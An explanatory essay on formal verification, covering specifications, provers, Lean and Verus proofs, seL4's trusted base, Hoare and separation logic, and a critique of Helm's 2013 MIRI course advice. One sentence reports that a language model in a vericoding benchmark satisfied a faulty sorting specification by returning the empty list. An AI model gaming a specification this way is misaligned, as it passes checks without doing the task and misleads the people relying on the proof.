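# Proving that software meets its specification, and why it matters for AI

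## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a computer program, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of what it should do. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, which historians often count as the first system in which a computer checked proofs. A few years later Robert Boyer and J Moore built a prover for theorems about Lisp programs. Engineers have since verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating systems, and chip makers routinely verify parts of their designs. Some people who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence want AI systems to be verified too, because they think a program on which a great deal depends should have a proof.

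### Some inputs and all inputs

A small program shows what a proof adds to a test. The function below multiplies a number by eight using three additions. It is adapted from *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a chapter in the guide to Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust.

```
fn octuple(n: i8) -> i8 {
    let double = n + n;
    let quadruple = double + double;
    quadruple + quadruple
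}
```

The type `i8` holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. A programmer who tries the function on 0, 3, −5 and 10 gets the correct results, 0, 24, −40 and 80, and might reasonably stop testing. For 16 the correct result is 128, which doesn't fit. Depending on the compiler's settings, the program then either halts with an error or returns −128. Only 32 of the 256 possible arguments, those from −16 to 15, give the correct result.

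A proof can cover all 32 cases without running the function. If `n` lies between −16 and 15, then `double` lies between −32 and 30, `quadruple` between −64 and 60, and the result between −128 and 120. All of these values fit the type, so every addition is exact and the result is 2 × 2 × 2 × `n`. The same reasoning, with larger bounds, would work for a version for 64-bit numbers, which has about 18 billion billion possible arguments.

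The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this case early, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969), using the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs to try, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication the full test would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to draw on how the mechanism works inside. His claim about testing is slightly overstated. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every member of a finite set of inputs does establish correctness.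 For `octuple` that takes only 256 quick runs, but few programs have so few inputs.

A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the proof assumes something false about the machine. The standard example is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's version contained a bug. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The bug is in the calculation of the midpoint, `(low + high) / 2`. When the list has roughly a billion elements or more, the sum can exceed the largest number that the type holds and come out negative. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids this.

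Bloch concluded that programmers should both prove and test their code, and still expect bugs. Dijkstra had offered a more specific remedy in 1969, in response to the objection that no real computer has perfect arithmetic. He proposed writing down which properties of the arithmetic a proof relies on and making the implementation responsible for supplying them. One of his own examples needed exact whole numbers from 0 up to twice the input. Modern tools enforce something close to this, and one of them, Verus, would have reported an error in Bentley's midpoint line. According to Verus' *Integer types*, a number in a specification can grow without limit, but the tool reports an error for an addition in running code unless it can show that the result fits.

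### Specifications, provers and kernels

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. For `octuple` it takes two lines:

```
requires -16 <= n < 16
ensures  result == 8 * n
```

The first line is a precondition, which the caller must meet, and the second is a postcondition, which the function's result must meet. Verus checks each function separately against these lines. A call to `octuple(20)` fails because 20 breaks the precondition. A call to `octuple(10)` passes, and the calling code may then rely on the answer being 80. If the programmer leaves out the postcondition, Verus rejects the claim that `octuple(10)` is 80, even though it is true, because Verus uses only the function's specification, not its body, when checking the code that calls it. This keeps each proof small, but somebody has to write all those conditions, which according to the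 guide takes substantial time in a large program.

The conditions also have to be the right ones. If the postcondition had required only that the result be even, a function that always returned 0 would have passed. Engineers call a specification vacuous when a useless program can satisfy it, and no prover will report this as an error.

Who finds the proof depends on the tool. An automated prover searches for a proof or a counterexample without step-by-step guidance. Verus uses a common kind of automated prover, an SMT solver, which decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. For `octuple`, the solver in effect checks whether any `n` meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. If it proves that no such `n` exists, the function is correct. Dafny, a programming language with specifications built in, and F*, a functional language from Microsoft Research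 and the French institute Inria, work in largely the same way, though F* also lets users build parts of a proof by hand.

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which a person or an AI builds a proof that the program checks. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until recently) and Isabelle. ACL2, the descendant of Boyer and Moore's prover, is between an interactive prover and an automatic one. It does much of the searching itself, and the user guides it by choosing which smaller theorems to have it prove first.

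The usual reason to trust a proof from a proof assistant more than the software it is about is that a small part of the assistant, the kernel, checks every step. Lean's reference manual describes a kernel that does nothing except check proofs. A large body of separate code, the tactics, searches for proofs, and this code can be complex and may contain bugs. A bad tactic can fail to find a proof, but the kernel still checks any proof it finds. SMT solvers usually don't separate searching from checking in this way, so users of Verus and Dafny, which rely on these solvers, have to trust a much larger program.

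Most tools also let users assume a statement without proving it, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. In Verus, a programmer can write `assume` in front of a statement, and the solver will treat it as true. Assuming something false makes everything provable, including that 2 + 2 = 5, so a finished proof should contain no `assume`. Lean's equivalent is the word `sorry`. A Lean theorem can look finished in the editor while another theorem it depends on still contains a `sorry`, but a single command lists every axiom the theorem depends on and reveals whether a `sorry` remains.

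Lean's developers call for stricter checks on proofs from people or machines that a user has no reason to trust, and they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. In their strictest procedure, the user first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proposed proof in an isolated environment, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker or both, and confirms that it proves the theorem the user stated. The user's statement may still not mean what it appears to mean, because the software doesn't check for that.

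A pure function is one whose result depends only on its arguments and which changes nothing else. `octuple` is pure, so it returns 80 every time it is given 10. A side effect is anything code does besides return a value, such as changing memory, writing a file or printing to the screen. A function that adds its argument to a running total and returns the total has a side effect. Two calls with 10 will give different answers, so you have to know what happened before a call to reason about it. Functional programming is a style that builds programs mostly from pure functions, as in Haskell or Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Imperative programming, the usual style in C++ or Python, works by changing stored values step by step.

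### From intention to hardware

At least four links connect what a person wants to what a computer does. The person's intention becomes a specification, programmers write source code to meet it, a compiler translates the source code into instructions for a processor, and the processor carries them out. A typical proof covers only the link from specification to source code. The trusted base is everything else that must be right for the proof to hold for the running program.

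The guide *Trust*, following a list by Mario Carneiro, sets out what users of Lean have to trust. Anyone who relies on a proof about a Lean program trusts that Lean's logic is sound, that a checker has checked the proof, and that the computer running the checker worked correctly. Anyone who then runs the program also trusts the Lean compiler that turns it into C, the second compiler that turns the C into machine instructions, and any hand-written replacements for parts of the Lean code. These last three are outside the kernel, and the proof does not cover them.

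The proofs of seL4 cover more than most. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). The research paper *seL4* reported a machine-checked proof that 8,700 lines of C meet an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware are correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some processor architectures, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on those. The proofs still assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the management of the processor's caches, as well as the correct behaviour of any device that can write to memory directly. The proof that secrets do not leak doesn't cover leaks through timing.

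| Link | Typical proof about source code | seL4 | Compiled Lean program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | Not covered | Not covered, though further proofs tie the specification to stated security properties | Not covered |
| Specification to source code | Covered | Covered for the C code; assembly and boot code assumed | Covered, for whatever the user has proved |
| Source code to compiled code | Assumed | Covered on some architectures | Assumed |
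| Compiled code to what the hardware does | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

The seL4 developers regard their assumptions as an achievement, and I think that's fair in one respect, because a reviewer who once had to doubt thousands of lines of code can concentrate on a few specific places. They advise anyone worried about the proof to focus on those places rather than on the prover. Engineers know how to shrink the assumptions in the middle of the chain, but no theorem can establish the ones at the two ends, that the chip is free of manufacturing faults and that the specification captures what its author wanted.

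### Helm's course list

In 2013 Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, recommended university courses for people who wanted to work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would reliably act in humanity's interest. *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013) listed functional programming near the top. Automated program verification came further down, where Helm explained that students who had learned to write functional code could then use theorem provers to help check that it matched its specification.

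Helm's case rests on three claims. The first is that imperative languages get their power from side effects, so programs written in them "can't be efficiently machine checked for safety or correctness". He hoped that the first self-modifying AIs would be written in functional languages, and suggested learning Haskell or Scheme, although Scheme permits side effects. The second is that all large programs without formal verification are full of errors. The third is that badly designed AI could cause disasters, so it calls for world-class caution.

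To assess the claim about side effects, we can look at how proofs about pure functions and proofs about changing memory go in practice. To assess the claim about errors, we need to count them in both verified and ordinary programs. Dijkstra gave a reason to expect the claim about errors to be true: if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of about pᴺ. If faults are independent, a program with a thousand components, each 99% likely to be correct, has about 4 chances in 100,000 of having no faults. But we can infer little from this about how many errors remain or how much they matter.

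The claim about disasters is the hardest to connect to proofs. A badly designed AI might match its specification perfectly if the bad design is in the specification. Helm seems to have seen part of this, since he opened the list by calling Friendly AI mostly a mathematics problem because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory. A colleague added in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophical. There was therefore not yet anything to verify a program against. Helm also pictured people programming an entire AI out of algorithms. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes largely from numbers set in training rather than from handwritten code, so a proof about the surrounding software differs from a proof about the network or about what the AI does in the world.

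The sharpest objection in the comments was to the programming advice. jimrandomh argued that the divide between functional and imperative languages was not real, and that it mattered less to provability than how complicated a language is and how good its type system is (the rules a compiler uses to reject code that mixes up kinds of data). He later said the difference was in style rather than language, since most major languages allow both styles, and that much imperative code follows a dozen or so patterns that a tool can translate into functional form. Helm conceded that a badly written functional program could be harder to check than a skilful imperative one, but held that functional style was plainly easier in the average and best cases. Another commenter thought the difference was real but a matter of degree.

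Taken literally, Helm's claim was wrong, or at least too strong. seL4 is written mostly in C, an imperative language with a weak type system, and Verus is a tool for verifying Rust, which is also largely imperative. Helm may still be right about "efficiently", depending on how much extra work side effects make for whoever writes the proof.

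## How a functional program is proved correct

Helm prefers functional code because, in a pure program, anyone can replace a call with the function's definition, with the arguments filled in, and get the same result. So `octuple(5) + octuple(5)` equals `2 * octuple(5)`, as in school algebra. The rule fails with side effects. If `add` is the running-total function described earlier and the total starts at 0, `add(5) + add(5)` is 5 + 10 = 15, while `2 * add(5)` is 10. Reasoning by replacement is called equational reasoning, and proofs about functional programs consist largely of it and induction.

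### Sorting by replacement

Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. The Lean version below follows *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a Lean course, with shorter names and added comments.

```
def insert (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []     => [x]                        -- nothing to compare with
  | h :: t => if x ≤ h then x :: h :: t  -- the right place for x
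              else h :: insert x t       -- keep looking

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []     => []
  | h :: t => insert h (sort t)
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, and `h :: t` is a list with first item `h` and remaining items `t`, so `[1, 2]` is short for `1 :: 2 :: []`. `Nat` is the type of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no upper limit. If `x` is no larger than the first item, `insert` puts `x` in front. Otherwise `insert` keeps the first item in place and inserts `x` into the rest. `sort` sorts everything after the first item and then inserts the first item into the result.

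Running the program on `[3, 1, 2]` takes nothing but replacement:

```
sort [3, 1, 2]
= insert 3 (sort [1, 2])
= insert 3 (insert 1 (sort [2]))
= insert 3 (insert 1 (insert 2 (sort [])))
= insert 3 (insert 1 (insert 2 []))
= insert 3 (insert 1 [2])
= insert 3 [1, 2]          because 1 ≤ 2
= 1 :: insert 3 [2]        because 3 > 1
= 1 :: 2 :: insert 3 []    because 3 > 2
= [1, 2, 3]
```

The same steps work with letters in place of specific numbers. For any number `a`, `sort [a]` equals `insert a []`, which equals `[a]`, so `sort` returns every one-item list unchanged. A two-item list `[a, b]` requires two cases, depending on whether `a ≤ b`. The number of cases grows with the length of the list, so calculation alone cannot cover lists of every length.

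### Induction over lists

Every list is either empty or has the form `h :: t`, where `t` is a shorter list. We can therefore prove a statement about all lists by proving it for `[]` and then for `h :: t`, assuming it holds for `t`. This method is called structural induction, and the assumption is called the induction hypothesis. The method suits functional programs because a recursive function on lists usually has the same two cases.

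Course notes from the University of Nottingham give the example of `++`, a function that joins two lists. Its definition works through the left-hand list item by item, so `[] ++ l = l` follows directly. Proving `l ++ [] = l` needs induction, because the unknown list is on the left and the definition can't be applied until we know whether `l` is empty. If `l` is `h :: t`, then `(h :: t) ++ []` unfolds to `h :: (t ++ [])`, and the induction hypothesis turns `t ++ []` into `t`.

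Some provers derive the right form of induction from a function's definition. In *Defining Recursive Functions in Isabelle/HOL*, Krauss defines a function that puts a separator between neighbouring items in a list, with separate cases for the empty list, a single item, and two or more items. Isabelle produces an induction rule with the same three cases. Once Krauss selects that rule, an automatic method completes his sample proof.

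A list is sorted when no item is larger than any item after it. The main lemma for insertion sort is that if `l` is sorted, then `insert x l` is sorted too, and the proof of this lemma follows the structure of the code.

- If `l` is empty, the result is `[x]`, which has no two items to compare.
- If `l` is `h :: t` and `x ≤ h`, the result is `x :: h :: t`. We assumed that `h :: t` is sorted, so `h` is no larger than anything in `t`. As `x` is no larger than `h`, it is no larger than anything after it.
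- If `l` is `h :: t` and `x > h`, the result is `h :: insert x t`. The list `t` is sorted, being part of a sorted list, so by the induction hypothesis `insert x t` is sorted. It remains to show that `h` is no larger than anything in `insert x t`. The items there are `x`, which is larger than `h`, and the items of `t`, none of which is smaller than `h`.

In the last case, Lean won't accept the proof without two easily missed facts. One is that the list returned by `insert` contains only the inserted item and the items that were already there, which needs its own proof. The other is that if `x ≤ h` is false, then `h ≤ x` is true. That holds for whole numbers but not for ordinary floating-point numbers, which include a "not a number" value that fails every such comparison. The theorem therefore doesn't carry over to lists of floating-point numbers, although the code would be almost the same.

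Given the lemma, the proof that `sort` always returns a sorted list is a short induction. `sort []` is `[]`, which is sorted. `sort (h :: t)` is `insert h (sort t)`. By the induction hypothesis, `sort t` is sorted, so by the lemma, `insert h (sort t)` is sorted too.

### Sorted is not enough

This theorem is also true of a function that ignores its input and returns `[]`, because an empty list has nothing out of order. As a specification, "the output is sorted" is vacuous. The missing clause is that the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same items, each occurring the same number of times. In Lean, with `∀` for "for every", `∧` for "and" and `~` for "is a permutation of", a correct sorting function is one that satisfies this:

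```
def CorrectSort (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, Sorted (f xs) ∧ f xs ~ xs
```

The permutation clause is also insufficient on its own, because a function that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it. *Specifications in Practice* wrongly says in its commentary that a function returning the empty list would satisfy this clause alone. The formal definition right below the commentary is correct. Lean checks the definitions and theorems in a file, but not the English around them.

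If a list can contain repeated items, the specification must also account for how many times each one occurs. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) splits correctness into the same two clauses, but describes a simpler test for permutations: every item of either list occurs in the other. The paper restricts this test to lists without repeated items. With repeats, a function that turned `[2, 1, 1]` into `[1, 2]` would pass. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a language model found a similar gap, satisfying a faulty specification for sorting and removing duplicates by returning the empty list.

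The proof of the permutation clause goes through the same cases. The lemma is that `insert x l` is a permutation of `x :: l`. When `l` is empty or `x` goes in front, the two lists are identical. Otherwise the result is `h :: insert x t`, which by the induction hypothesis is a permutation of `h :: x :: t`, and swapping the first two items gives `x :: h :: t`. In the Lean course, the complete proof takes about fifty lines and the program takes six. The usual textbook version, which shifts items around inside an array, is harder to verify. One reason, given in Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)*, is that partway through an insertion the array isn't a permutation of its original contents.

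For lists of numbers, the two clauses allow exactly one output for each input, so a program that meets them must return the sorted list. Few specifications are this strict. If the items were customer records sorted by age, the clauses would allow two customers of the same age to appear in either order. The clauses also don't limit how long the program takes. A function that tried every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one would satisfy `CorrectSort`, but it would be far too slow on a list of thirty items.

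The wording of a specification also affects how hard the proof is. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook for Rocq, defines a list as sorted if each item is no larger than the next. It also gives definitions by position, which require the item at position i to be no larger than the item at position j whenever i < j. Many people would find these more natural, but the definitions must account for positions beyond the end of the list. Although all the definitions are equivalent, the textbook rates the insertion lemma as a three-star exercise with the neighbour definition and a five-star one with positions. It advises anyone who needs the harder version to prove the easier one and then prove the two definitions equivalent.

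An older edition of the chapter, Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, also points out that proving two different-looking definitions equivalent is some evidence that neither contains a mistake. It isn't proof, because the same person may have made the same mistake in both.

### Why every function has to finish

A function that runs forever is a more serious problem in a proof assistant than in most programming languages. It can introduce a contradiction, because its definition is also an equation that later proofs may use. Krauss gives the example f(n) = f(n) + 1. Run as a program, this function would call itself forever. If it were accepted as an equation about numbers, we could subtract f(n) from both sides and conclude that 0 = 1. Any statement could then be proved, including the false claim that the empty list is a correct sorting of `[3, 1, 2]`.

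Isabelle, Rocq and Lean therefore work with total functions, which return a result for every argument of the right type. Lean can tell automatically that `sort` terminates because the function calls itself only on `t`, which is a strictly smaller part of `h :: t`. This check depends on the form of the code, so small changes can make it fail. Lean's reference manual shows a countdown function that passes when it matches its argument against the pattern `n' + 1`, but fails when it is rewritten in an equivalent form that tests `n == 0` and subtracts 1. If the programmer writes `n = 0` instead, Lean's automation can build a termination proof from the test.

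When no argument gets smaller, the programmer has to supply a measure, a whole number that falls with every call. Krauss gives the example of a function that adds up the numbers from i to N by calling itself on i + 1. The counter i grows, but N + 1 − i shrinks, and the function stops once i has passed N. He estimates that Isabelle's short, fully automatic command can define about 80% of the functions that come up in practice.

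Lean also lets a programmer skip the termination proof by marking a function `partial`, which is convenient for code that nobody intends to verify. The function compiles and runs as usual, but the kernel treats it as an opaque constant, so almost nothing can be proved about its results. Even a function that is proved to terminate can take longer than anyone is prepared to wait.

### Proofs as values

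Lean and Rocq treat a proposition as a type, and a proof as a value of that type. A true proposition has at least one value, while a false one, such as 1 = 0, has none. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every list is a function that takes a list and returns a proof that it holds for that list.

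So the theorem that `sort` returns sorted lists is itself a short functional program:

```
theorem sort_sorted : ∀ xs, Sorted (sort xs)
  | []     => List.Pairwise.nil
  | h :: t => insert_sorted h (sort t) (sort_sorted t)
```

The proof is a recursive function. For the empty list, it returns Lean's library proof that `[]` is sorted. For `h :: t`, it calls itself on `t` to get the induction hypothesis, a proof that `sort t` is sorted, and passes that to `insert_sorted`, the lemma about insertion.

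To check the second case, the kernel computes the type of the expression on the right. `insert_sorted h (sort t)` takes a proof of `Sorted (sort t)`, and `sort_sorted t` has that type, so the whole expression has the type `Sorted (insert h (sort t))`. The required type is `Sorted (sort (h :: t))`, and the two match once the kernel replaces `sort (h :: t)` with its definition. A proof about some other list would have caused a type error, much like passing text to a function that takes a number.

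A second reason to insist on termination is that a proof that called itself on the same list, instead of a shorter one, would be circular. A post on the Lean blog gives the example of a function that only calls itself and so could be given any return type. If Lean accepted this function without restriction, its return type could be 1 = 0, and the function would count as a proof that 1 = 0. Lean prevents this by accepting a `partial` function only if its return type is known to have at least one value.

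Types can also carry the specification. The type below contains only lists that are sorted permutations of `xs`:

```
{ ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ ys ~ xs }
```

A value of this type is a list together with a proof that the list meets both conditions. For `xs = [3, 1, 2]`, the list can only be `[1, 2, 3]`. A function with this return type can't return `[]` for a non-empty input, because no proof exists that `[]` meets the conditions. Writing the proof into the function often takes less code in total than proving a theorem afterwards, but it makes the function harder to read.

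### ML, Lisp and Lean

Functional languages and provers developed together. In 1972, at Stanford, the computer scientist Robin Milner built LCF, a proof checker for a logic of computable functions devised by Dana Scott. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two faults in it: stored proofs filled the computer's memory, and users could not easily add their own proof commands. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973, where he and his colleagues designed a new language to fix both. They called it ML, for "Meta Language", and Standard ML and OCaml descend from it.

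ML solved the memory problem of storing whole proofs by making "theorem" a protected type. Its only built-in values were axioms, and only the logic's rules of inference could produce new ones. ML's type checker rejected any program that tried to make a theorem another way. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, quotes the 1979 LCF manual as saying that whatever procedures a user defined, "all values of type thm must be theorems". The system could therefore discard the steps of a proof and keep only the result.

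It also made user-written tactics safe, as the kernel does in Lean. Milner represented a tactic as a function that breaks a goal into smaller goals, and wrote other functions that combine tactics. According to Gordon, this is why ML was a functional language.

Many later provers reused LCF's design or code. Paulson (2022) recalls in *Memories* that his Cambridge version of LCF attracted no interest for its original purpose, but that its code became the basis of the HOL88 prover, of early experiments that led to Coq, and of the first version of the Nuprl prover. Unlike LCF, Lean keeps each proof as a value, so a separately written kernel can check it again. LCF threw the proof away and relied on ML's type checker to protect the theorem when it was made.

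This protection depends on the rules being correct. Gordon writes that HOL's first rules for introducing definitions "seemed 'obviously correct'", until two people independently discovered that a permitted definition could make the logic inconsistent. The developers added conditions to prevent this and commissioned the logician Andrew Pitts to show that the revised rules were safe, which he did with informal proofs on paper.

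Boyer and Moore's prover, built in Edinburgh in the same years, proved theorems about programs in pure Lisp, a version of the language without assignment to variables. It used each function's definition directly as an equation. When a proof needed induction, the prover based the induction on how the functions in the conjecture called themselves. Its successor, ACL2, still works on a side-effect-free subset of Lisp.

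Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013. It can serve as both a programming language and a prover because its proofs, like its programs, are functional programs that one type checker can check. Its developers have written most of Lean in Lean.

### From proof to running code

Extraction turns a verified function in Rocq or Isabelle into a program that a company can ship, by translating it into an ordinary language such as OCaml or Haskell and deleting the proofs. If a function returns a list together with a proof that the list is sorted, the extracted version returns just the list. Deleting the proof doesn't change the result, because the proof had no effect on which list the function returned. The verified C compiler CompCert gets most of its executable code this way.

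Some definitions can't be extracted. Krauss defines a test for even numbers with two equations, `ev (2 * n) = True` and `ev (2 * n + 1) = False`. Isabelle accepts them because they determine the result for every number. But they don't give a procedure for finding n, so Isabelle's code generator can't turn them into ML. The proofs above are about whole numbers with no upper limit, but if an engineer tells the extractor to use 64-bit machine integers for speed, any arithmetic in the program can overflow, as it did in Bentley's binary search.

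Lean's compiler works from the recursive definition as the programmer wrote it, while the kernel checks a translation that replaces the recursion with a more basic construction. Hand-written replacements for functions, which Lean users have to trust, add another risk. If a replacement is wrong, the theorems still hold for the original function, but the running program does something else.

SampCert is a verified Lean library that generates the random noise used to protect personal data in statistics. Its developers wrote an extractor for their code, so anyone relying on the deployed program has to trust that extractor instead of Lean's compiler. Amazon uses SampCert in a data-sharing service. According to Lean's developers, the library has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and for one common kind of noise it runs over twice as fast as an unverified alternative. So proving a program correct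 needn't make it slow, at least when specialists do the work.

Liquid Haskell, which Niki Vazou, Eric Seidel and Ranjit Jhala released in 2014, lets programmers prove properties of Haskell programs without switching to another language. They attach conditions to ordinary types, forming refinement types, and an SMT solver checks that the program meets the conditions. For example, the type `{v:Int | v >= 0}` contains only the non-negative integers. A programmer can define a sorted list as one in which every later item is at least as large as the first, and the rest of the list is also sorted.

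For `insert`, the solver then checks much the same cases as the proof by hand, but nobody has to write them out. In the case where `x > h`, it uses the fact that `x` and all the items of `t` are at least `h`. Since `insert` works for any type of item that can be compared, it also works for the type "numbers that are at least `h`", so everything in its result is at least `h`. Proving sortedness this way takes the programmer almost no extra work. Showing that the output is a permutation takes more annotation, and for harder properties the programmer has to write proofs.

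### Loops and crashes in Haskell

Haskell, unlike Isabelle, doesn't require functions to be total. Joachim Breitner illustrates the difference with a short function, `spin`, that should return true or false. It crashes on one input because its definition has no matching case, and on another it calls itself forever. The compiler accepts both calls as expressions of type `Bool`, although neither produces a value.

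Equational reasoning usually ignores the possibility that a computation never finishes, so strictly speaking it is invalid. *Fast and Loose Reasoning is Morally Correct* (Danielsson, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) lists familiar laws that fail for this reason. For example, one law states that taking the first component of the pair (x, y) gives x. This is false in ML if y never finishes, because an ML program computes both components before it forms the pair. Anyone who assumes the law anyway can prove that any two values are equal.

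The law that reversing a list twice gives back the original also fails in Haskell. Lists there can be infinite, and reversing an infinite list never produces anything. The law also fails for a list whose first item is known but whose remainder loops forever when computed. Danielsson and colleagues consider a program that reverses a list and adds a number to each item, and prove that a second program undoes it. In a language of total functions, the proof takes a few lines of replacement. In Haskell, the proof must also keep track of the conditions that the list is finite, that every item is fully defined and that each function preserves these properties.

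"Fast and Loose Reasoning Is Morally Correct" proves that functional programmers can mostly leave out conditions about undefined or infinite values and reason as if every function were total. If they prove two programs equal this way, then for ordinary data, such as lists of numbers, the programs give equal results in the real language on every finite, fully defined input. In particular, if one program finishes on such an input, so does the other.

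The theorem covers only a small language whose programs may recurse in a few controlled ways, and a programmer who uses Haskell's unrestricted recursion has to show separately that the function is total. The language also lacks functions that work on items of any type, which Haskell programmers use constantly. In one of the paper's examples, reasoning directly about undefined values was arguably more concise than ignoring them, and the result also held for infinite lists.

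A Haskell copy of `sort` therefore behaves as proved on finite lists of fully computed whole numbers, but it never returns on an infinite list. Liquid Haskell requires a termination proof by default for a related reason. A looping expression in Haskell can have any type, including one with an impossible condition attached, and the solver could prove anything from that condition. Learning Haskell, as Helm advised, is good training in equational reasoning, but writing a program in Haskell doesn't by itself make the equations true.

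## How programs that change memory are proved

Most software changes memory as it runs. Rules for proving such programs have existed since 1969, and the extra work that side effects create is fairly specific. Both facts count against Helm's claim that side effects stop a machine from checking programs efficiently. If that claim were right, most software would be out of reach of proof.

### Hoare's rules

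*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) used a three-part statement to describe what a program does. The statement is now usually written `{P} C {Q}` and called a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

The rule for assignment replaces every `x` in Q with `f` to give the condition that must be true before `x := f` so that Q is true after it. For the command `x := x + 1` and the postcondition `x < 10`, this gives `x + 1 < 10`, or `x < 9`. This is called the weakest precondition because it admits every starting value that works. The condition `x = 3` would also guarantee the result, but it would exclude every other value that works. For several assignments in a row, the calculation starts with the last one and works backwards.

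Substitution alone can't handle a loop, because we don't know in advance how many times to substitute. Hoare's rule for loops needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. When the loop stops, the invariant is still true and the loop's test is false, and the postcondition has to follow from those two facts.

Hoare's example divides `x` by `y` using repeated subtraction, which leaves a quotient `q` and a remainder `r`. All four are non-negative integers.

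```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

The invariant is `x = r + y × q`. It is true at the start, when `r` is `x` and `q` is 0. To check that one pass keeps it true, we work backwards through the body:

```
x = r + y × q                 needed after  q := 1 + q
x = r + y × (1 + q)           needed before it, so after  r := r − y
x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q)     needed before that
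x = r + y × q                 the same thing, by algebra, as y ≤ r
```

The last line is the invariant again. When the loop stops, `y ≤ r` is false, so `r` is smaller than `y` and is the remainder.

Hoare pointed out that a proof of this kind doesn't show that the program finishes. If `y` is 0, this loop runs forever because subtracting 0 never makes `r` smaller, yet the proof is still valid. To prove that the loop finishes, we need a measure that falls on every pass, as with recursive functions. Here `r` works if `y` is greater than 0.

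We could write the same calculation as a pure recursive function with `r` and `q` as arguments. Proving it correct by induction would need essentially the same formula. So changing the value of a variable doesn't in itself make a proof harder.

### Two names for one cell

Hoare's assignment rule can fail when two names refer to the same place in memory. Suppose we know that `x = 1`, and the program runs `y := 2`. Since `y` doesn't occur in `x = 1`, the substitution changes nothing, and the rule implies that `x` is still 1. That is correct if `x` and `y` are different cells, but if they are the same cell, `x` is now 2. Hoare knew about the problem and listed pointers, which are stored addresses that a program uses to reach other parts of memory, among the features that "present real difficulty". His rules also assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects.

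One remedy is to state which pointers refer to different cells, but 100 pointers form 4,950 pairs. Someone writing a procedure can't list every pair, because future callers will have cells of their own.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the difference into the notation. `x ↦ 1` means that the cell at address `x` holds 1. `P ∗ R` means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and R of the other. So `x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 5` can only be true if `x` and `y` are different cells. The central rule is the frame rule, in which the triple above the line implies the one below it:

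```
    {P} C {Q}
─────────────────
{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}
```

Under the frame rule, if C needs only the memory that P describes, then any statement R that was true of the rest of memory is still true after C runs, provided C doesn't assign to any variable that R mentions. In the example, we prove that writing 2 to the cell turns `y ↦ 5` into `y ↦ 2`, and the frame rule lets us add `x ↦ 1` to both the precondition and the postcondition.

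This restores local reasoning. A proof about a procedure needs to mention only the memory cells that the procedure uses, and it then holds for every caller, whatever else is in memory. The main extra work that side effects create is specifying which memory each procedure uses and proving that it uses no other. Pure functions don't require this work because they change nothing.

### Searching for a counterexample

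Hoare called even his own short proof "excessively tedious". Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus automate most of the tedium. The programmer writes the code, the specification and the loop invariants. The tool turns these into formulas, and an SMT solver looks for a counterexample. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, work through a Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers, shown here with slightly different formatting:

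```
fn upper_bound(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (ub: i32)
    ensures forall|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() ==> a[i] <= ub
{
    let mut ub = 0;
    for i in 0..a.len()
        invariant forall|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= ub
    {
        if a[i] > ub { ub = a[i]; }
    }
    return ub
}
```

The invariant is that `ub` is at least as large as every element seen so far. Verus has to show that the invariant is true at the start, stays true after each pass, and implies the postcondition at the end. To check a pass, Verus assumes that the invariant holds before it and uses the solver to look for a case in which the invariant fails after it.

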